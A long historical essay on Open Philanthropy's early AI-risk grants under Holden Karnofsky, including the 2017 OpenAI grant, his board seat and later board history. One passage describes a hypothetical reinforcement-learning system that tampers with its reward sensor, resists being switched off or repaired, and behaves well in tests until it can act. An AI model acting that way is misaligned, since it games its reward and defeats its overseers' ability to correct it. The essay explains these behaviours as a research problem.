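Ten years later, Karnofsky's forecast looks cautious. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI now does some of the research. But when AI models designed evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines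 Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, about eight years before Karnofsky's 20-year period ends. That milestone falls short of transformative AI. It is reached when a company building advanced AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

### Importance

Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm. He worried mainly about two kinds of harm that could reach a global scale. One was misuse, in which people use AI, or technologies that AI helps them develop, to seize power or cause destruction. Open Philanthropy's staff had already described such dangers in a brief investigation published in August 2015. Open Philanthropy credited Amodei with suggesting that if one country expected another to automate its military strategy, the expectation alone could upset nuclear deterrence.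 He thought this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI.

Accident risks come from systems that pursue the wrong goal, or pursue a goal in ways that nobody expected. In Bostrom's example, a factory AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth into paperclips. It does exactly what its makers specified, which was not what they wanted. Karnofsky thought that programmers might miss such behaviour in testing, because it might appear only in complicated real situations and look at first like clever problem-solving. He didn't consider a catastrophic accident very likely, since he expected people to take precautions. He gave less attention to job losses, which he thought would probably come gradually and attract other funders.

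He argued that the stakes more than made up for a discount such as a 10% chance of relevance within 20 years, but he gave no figures to show this. As a rough illustration with invented values, suppose a policy reform is certain to matter and is worth one unit to each of 320 million Americans. A cause with a 10% chance of mattering would need stakes ten times as large, or 3.2 billion units, to be equally important. A disaster that took one unit from each of the world's 7.4 billion people would exceed that.

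But transformative AI might arrive and do no great harm. If it had a one in twenty chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall probability of catastrophe would be 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. To match the reform, the stakes would then have to be 200 times as large, which is 64 billion units, or about nine for each person alive. With Karnofsky's more secure figure of 1% in place of 10%, they would have to be about 86 units per person. A catastrophe that killed most people would probably do that much harm, even without counting future generations. So the argument holds even if the probabilities are fairly low, provided that grants can reduce the risk.

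### Neglectedness and tractability

Karnofsky considered the cause highly neglected. The few organisations working on it were mostly connected to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream machine learning. Academic researchers had little incentive to take it up. Musk was now putting his time and significant funding into OpenAI, a new nonprofit laboratory, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. He thought the field lacked people, which is consistent with the FLI competition having left few excellent proposals unfunded. He wanted top researchers to play leading roles in the work, and more institutions to study how governments and companies should respond to transformative AI.

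Tractability had been his biggest doubt. He had once thought that transformative AI might easily be more than a century away, and that its methods would differ so much from current ones that early safety research would be useless. The 20-year forecast weakened that objection, since AI developed that soon was more likely to resemble existing systems. His advisers had also shown him problems that researchers could start on immediately.

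One of these problems concerned reinforcement learning. DeepMind had built a program that learned to play Atari games by treating the score as its reward, and it could raise the score only by playing well. A more capable system acting in the real world might find a way to alter the sensor that reports its reward so that it always showed the maximum. The system would then have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or repairing the sensor. Altering the sensor is a correct solution by the rules of the system's training, and the system might behave well in every test until it had learned enough to try it. The research problem is to design a system that pursues a real goal in the world instead of the signal meant to measure it.

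In the August 2015 investigation, Open Philanthropy's staff had mentioned the same behaviour as a possible reason for reassurance, because a machine that set its own reward to the maximum might do nothing else and so threaten no one. In Karnofsky's account, the system goes on to protect its reward from people. The behaviour is dangerous only if that happens, and in 2016 he had no experiment to show that it would.

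He thought that philanthropists were especially good at supporting new fields over many years, and that having more people with technical skills think about AI risk would be useful even if their first research projects failed.

### Objections and the search for critics

Karnofsky worried, with reason, that he was in an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists. In 2015 his staff had considered what it meant that so many researchers had signed FLI's open letter. They saw reason for concern if the signatories supported work on keeping control of advanced AI, and also if the signatories had not thought about the question, because then the people best placed to examine the risk were not doing so. Dewey's background created a similar difficulty. He had worked for FLI and the Future of Humanity Institute and had been a research associate at MIRI, and Karnofsky listed these connections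 as a strength because they helped Open Philanthropy avoid mistakes.

Karnofsky responded to the worry by seeking outside researchers' views, especially from sceptics. In the two months before the post, Open Philanthropy asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers whom its staff did not already know well, and held 25. About three-quarters of these were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive, so Karnofsky became slightly more confident in the plan.

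A slight change was about right. A few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample underrepresented the strongest sceptics, whose views mattered most. Most of those who did talk had not thought much about the subject, and some may have been reluctant to discourage a foundation that was about to start funding their field. The conversations were confidential, which presumably made people franker but left outsiders with only Karnofsky's summary. They are decent evidence that mainstream researchers would not resent the work, but much weaker evidence on whether the risk was real or the forecast sound.

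Karnofsky acknowledged that planning for such a distant and poorly understood technology might be futile. He therefore preferred work that would be useful in many futures, above all training people, to work that depended on a precise prediction.

He took the danger of harmful publicity more seriously. He thought that attempts to draw attention to AI risk had already contributed to exaggerated press coverage, which could make AI researchers hostile to the subject. He planned to consult widely before making large grants, to rely on technical experts, and to keep mentioning the benefits of AI.

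Bad publicity could also lead to premature regulation, which Karnofsky expected to slow useful technology or drive research abroad. In 2015 the staff had argued that careful study of policy would make unwarranted laws less likely, and that governments might feel less need to intervene if they saw computer scientists taking the risks seriously. Karnofsky now added that the publicity had already made early regulation a real possibility. He was willing to fund analysts who would say when regulation was a good idea, even if for the foreseeable future they only argued against it. But he recognized that people paid to study misuse would have a reason to make it sound alarming.

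### The first grants

Open Philanthropy recommended more than $100 million in grants in 2016, including about $11 million for AI. Each of the other main causes received more money. The figures below, from Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, confirm that Open Philanthropy prioritized AI in staff time rather than funding.

| Cause | Target for 2016 | Recommended in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
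| Biosecurity | At least $10 million | About $21 million |
| Criminal justice reform | At least $10 million | About $20 million |
| Farm animal welfare | At least $10 million | About $15 million |
| AI risk | None | About $11 million |

Half of the AI money, $5,555,550 over five years, went to a new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy considered Russell more focused on the risks it cared about than any other mainstream academic of his seniority. Its staff hoped that a centre at a major university would make AI safety a normal part of computer science and an easier subject for students to take up. The grant probably made a large difference, because Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding, and the staff knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon. The grant averaged about $1.1 million a year, while Russell thought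 the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year. The staff recorded a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation among their advisers.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, which MIRI (2016) called the largest grant it had ever received. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but decided against it after an unusually thorough review. For the review, MIRI chose five recent results that it thought particularly good. Most were about "logical uncertainty", or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to check. Four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers (seven professors and a graduate student) assessed the four results that MIRI had written up, and Dewey spent about 100 hours studying the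 research programme.

The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive, though one praised a paper on how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years. This was a serious criticism, because Karnofsky had given the cause such a high priority on the grounds that AI might arrive that soon.

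The review also had limits. MIRI had predicted that, without much longer discussions, reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. No outsider assessed the result MIRI was proudest of, because it was still confidential. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most favourable.

Open Philanthropy gave the $500,000 partly because of this uncertainty and partly because MIRI had described the value alignment problem in detail years before most people took an interest. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. In 2017 it renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the annual sum it had rejected.

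Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) records an award of £1,620,452, then worth $1,995,425, to Bostrom's group at Oxford. Karnofsky counted it in the 2016 total because he and Tuna had approved it by then. The institute planned to put £1 million into its reserves, so it could offer jobs without waiting for the next academic grant, and to spend the rest on junior staff. Beckstead, who investigated the grant, considered *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far. His main doubt was that much of the institute's most important work came from Bostrom, who already had funding for his own research and gave junior colleagues little guidance.

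Another $2.4 million was for Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal. Open Philanthropy also recommended $199,000 for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to begin work on AI policy.

In March 2017 Karnofsky could not yet point to any tangible impact from the AI grants, but he kept the same staff on the cause. A few months later, in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) restated the forecast as a chance of more than 10% by 2036, so that the date would not move later each year. He reported that few other funders had appeared and that AI researchers had been easier to interest than expected. He was less sure how to build a field of experts on AI strategy and policy, because he could not find an academic discipline whose members had the right mix of skills.

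## The 2017 grant to OpenAI and the board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory about fifteen months old. This was far more than it had recommended for any other group working on AI risk. Under the terms recorded in Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support*, OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years, to spend as it chose, and Karnofsky would join its board. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

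### A partnership with a laboratory

OpenAI asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the larger partnership, according to Open Philanthropy (2017), an account that OpenAI's staff reviewed before publication. Open Philanthropy's staff then visited the laboratory and consulted their technical advisers, other AI companies and safety organisations. In later comments on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Moskovitz recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-chair, had been relaxed about the offer and would have been content with a refusal. Altman had already proposed Moskovitz to Musk in June 2015 as one of five people who would govern the new laboratory, according to an email in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

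Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It wanted to get close to an organisation in industry that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. If companies overtook universities in AI research, people who wanted to work on safety would need jobs inside the leading laboratories. Safety work there would also look more respectable to other researchers, and those laboratories would help shape policy once transformative AI seemed near.

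Open Philanthropy based the size of the grant on the forecast that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. If it did, they thought it fairly likely that OpenAI would have far more influence than any group working only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy's staff also found it very hard to plan ten years ahead, so they valued being in a position to react to events more than any particular line of research.

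These are good reasons to think that OpenAI would matter, but weaker reasons to think that one director could change what it did. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on the value alignment problem, analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. His leverage would be one vote and the possibility of another grant after three years.

The two organisations had once disagreed about openness. When OpenAI launched, its founders stressed the importance of distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy's staff thought this might reduce the risks, but that it might also be important to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and the staff knew of no clear remaining disagreement. They called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" with them. They also expected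 the two sides to start from different assumptions, and thought this would lead to useful discussions. Because the staff counted both agreement and disagreement in the grant's favour, this part of their argument is hard to test.

### Advisers, housemates and a fiancée

Open Philanthropy ended its account with a disclosure. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were researchers at OpenAI, technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky's housemates. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. (Moskovitz later thanked her for luring Karnofsky to San Francisco for his first meeting with him and Tuna.)

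The ties affected the case for the grant as well as its appearance. Open Philanthropy had relied "in large part" on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates. Amodei was also one of the three friends whose opinions had most influenced Karnofsky's forecast. So people who worked for OpenAI had helped persuade Karnofsky that transformative AI might come soon and that OpenAI might build it.

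Their judgment of OpenAI's prospects turned out to be very good. No one in the house could profit as a shareholder in 2017, because OpenAI had no shares. But the grant supported the employer of two of Karnofsky's housemates, and Open Philanthropy described no measures to keep these relationships from influencing the decision, so readers had to trust that Karnofsky would have made the same choice about a laboratory where he knew no one.

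### How large the grant was

OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges when it opened, but most of that money never arrived. Musk, the best-known backer, testified in April 2026 that he had given $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). By OpenAI's own count, reported by Fortune (2024), it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else as a nonprofit. If the second figure includes Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant, the grant was roughly a fifth of everything OpenAI raised as a nonprofit.

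Open Philanthropy's money mattered even more in 2017. Musk had usually given $5 million a quarter, but in August his money manager held back a payment and Musk told him to continue doing so. In notes that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman took on a conversation with him that November, Musk complains that he had not expected to be "70% of the cash contributions". OpenAI published the notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), while Musk was suing it. If Musk had given nearly all of his $38 million by the time of that conversation, the other donors had given about $16 million in total, and a first payment of $10 million from Open Philanthropy would have been more than half of that.

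Open Philanthropy had been comfortable with the size of the grant partly because OpenAI had other significant sources of money, but that reassurance lasted about five months. The grant was small compared with what OpenAI's founders wanted. In Brockman's notes, the most they could need for 2018 was $150 million, and by then the founders were telling Musk they would eventually have to raise $10 billion.

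Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was much larger than its grants to the rest of the field. OpenAI was to receive $10 million a year, about nine times the annual support for Russell's centre at Berkeley, and its total grant was sixty times MIRI's grant of the year before.

### What OpenAI got from the deal

Benjamin Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy got the seat mainly through its endorsement of OpenAI rather than its $30 million grant. Some people had called the seat cheap because the grant was only 3% of OpenAI's eventual endowment. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI had not asked for an amount of money that mattered to it, it must have wanted something else, and the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's public support for OpenAI as a safety venture. He worried most that people who came to the subject a year later would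 see that Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI as part of its safety work and also funded groups like MIRI, and might take this for a consensus that OpenAI was good for safety.

One commenter on Hoffman's post objected that he had given no evidence that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, since it already had famous founders and all the recruits it wanted. Another pointed out that pledges are not the same as money received, so $30 million might matter a lot. Hoffman replied that this would be no better, because Open Philanthropy would then be helping to expand an organisation that he thought increased the danger from AI.

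The later evidence favours the second commenter. OpenAI was short of cash, so Hoffman cannot infer from the size of the grant that OpenAI really wanted an endorsement. But his worry does not depend on OpenAI's motives. Open Philanthropy had publicly praised OpenAI's leaders and put its executive director on OpenAI's board, and newcomers could reasonably take that as approval. His reply also looks stronger now, because the money made up a substantial share of OpenAI's income.

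Other critics have also argued that the grant sped up AI development, and that even a slight acceleration could outweigh the benefits of a board seat by leaving less time to make powerful systems safe. Moskovitz answers that OpenAI would certainly have started without the grant. He thinks it would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so raised its next round and set up its for-profit company before 2019, though its first donors might have given more instead. He hopes that taking part "actually slowed acceleration" and is sceptical that it did the reverse. He was the donor, and he based his account on some messages from 2016 and a conversation with Karnofsky.

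The documents from Musk's lawsuit support the first of these alternatives better than the second. By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders were already negotiating a for-profit company in which Musk would hold a majority, and they would have had more reason to reach a deal with $10 million less a year. The original donors were unlikely to make up the difference. Musk was withholding money, and he told Brockman that people named on OpenAI's website had not contributed. But OpenAI (2018) welcomed several new donors that February, including Jaan Tallinn.

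This makes it likely that OpenAI would have survived without the grant, which few of the critics doubt. They ask whether the grant sped up its work, and that is uncertain. Without the grant, investors in 2018 might have offered little to a laboratory with few results, or they might have provided the billions it wanted a year earlier. Critics add that frontier research is unpredictable, so one more large experiment funded by a grant may be the one that impresses the next investor. The direct effect of $30 million was probably small compared with the investment that came later. The people who went to work at OpenAI may have mattered more, and if Open Philanthropy's approval encouraged any of them to go, Hoffman had identified the larger harm.

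### Karnofsky on the board

The most specific evidence of what Karnofsky did with the seat is an email of 22 September 2017. Two days earlier, talks about a for-profit company had collapsed, and Musk had told the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. The email was an exhibit at the 2026 trial of Musk's case, which accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that after three weeks an advisory jury sided with Altman and the judge dismissed the claims.

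Shivon Zilis, who handled Musk's dealings with OpenAI, wrote to update him on Altman's thinking. Altman had mentioned that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, but "hasn't firmly committed". Zilis also passed on Altman's figure of $100 million. The full text is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

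Karnofsky's view had therefore passed through two people before it reached Musk. Altman also had a motive to sound hopeful, since he had just said he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit and needed to show that donations could support it. Still, it would have been odd for Altman to invent this about a sitting director whom Musk could ask. The email is reasonable evidence that Karnofsky objected to the plan, but much weaker evidence that he was ready to pay $100 million to stop it.

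If Karnofsky did object, he at most delayed the move to a for-profit. On the day of the email, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another founder, said they would like to continue as a nonprofit, but Musk's threat is enough to explain that. By 6 November Brockman was writing that the two of them "truly want the b-corp", a kind of company with a public mission. OpenAI set up its for-profit company in 2019, while Karnofsky was a director. How he voted is not public, and Open Philanthropy does not appear to have made a second large grant.

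Karnofsky had the most formal power early in his time on the board. After Musk left in February 2018, the only other members were Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. By the end of 2019 the board had eight members, according to John Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which compares tax filings with old copies of OpenAI's website. Karnofsky stayed on the board after the three years of funding ended in 2020.

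Karnofsky resigned from the board in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. His wife, Daniela Amodei, had founded the rival company Anthropic with her brother and others early that year, so he had served on OpenAI's board for some months while she was building a competitor. OpenAI did not announce his departure at the time, and Loeber could date it only from the website, which stopped listing him between October and November.

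On 8 September 2021, OpenAI announced a new director, Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy (OpenAI, 2021). Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose her to take over his seat. A reader of Loeber's essay replied that the deal had covered only three years, so Karnofsky might have suggested Toner but could not have insisted on her.

In November 2023 Toner was one of four directors who dismissed Altman. He returned within days, and she lost her place on the board. Loeber had complained that she and another director, Tasha McCauley, were too close to Open Philanthropy to be independent, because both advised a research centre that it had largely funded. Critics of the grant make nearly the opposite complaint, that Open Philanthropy paid for influence and then failed to keep it. Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier, so the episode is poor evidence about his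 service. It is better evidence about Open Philanthropy's assumption in 2017 that a board seat was a way to influence OpenAI, since even a majority of the board could not keep Altman out.

### The funder's three questions

Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally each year and more thoroughly at the end of the three years. It said it would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to Open Philanthropy's thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading laboratories, and how far the two leaderships agreed about the risks. It did not promise to publish the reviews and does not appear to have published any, although it had published a long and fairly critical review of its much smaller grant to the Future of Life Institute.

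Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important. KTVU put the company's value at $852 billion in 2026. But if the grant helped OpenAI move faster, the company's success makes that more serious.

The leaders seem to have come to agree less. Within six months of the grant, Karnofsky was reportedly unhappy about the for-profit plan, and by the end of 2021 Amodei and Christiano had both left OpenAI. Christiano returned in September 2026, joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, the kind of statement Hoffman had found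 missing in 2017.

Karnofsky defended both OpenAI and the grant in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He agreed that faster progress in AI is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He stressed that much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in early decisions, though he did not describe any decision he had changed.

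Moskovitz comes closest to describing one. He says that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and urging the other leaders to spend time on them. He was unsure how much he could legally share, and he noted that it is hard to establish one director's influence on any board. OpenAI did serious safety research in those years. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano led its alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and contributed foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. But he was already working there when Open Philanthropy made the grant, so his research may not have needed Karnofsky's help.

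Karnofsky's thinking seems to have changed little. In early 2023 he gave up running Open Philanthropy to work on AI risk directly, leaving Berger as sole chief executive. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling the dangers of more capable models. He has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, who had also worked at OpenAI. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he argued that a leading AI company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures that competitors might copy and by trying out policies that regulators could later require. He had made much the same case in 2017 for working from inside a laboratory, and he has not publicly given any reasons to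 doubt it from his years on OpenAI's board.
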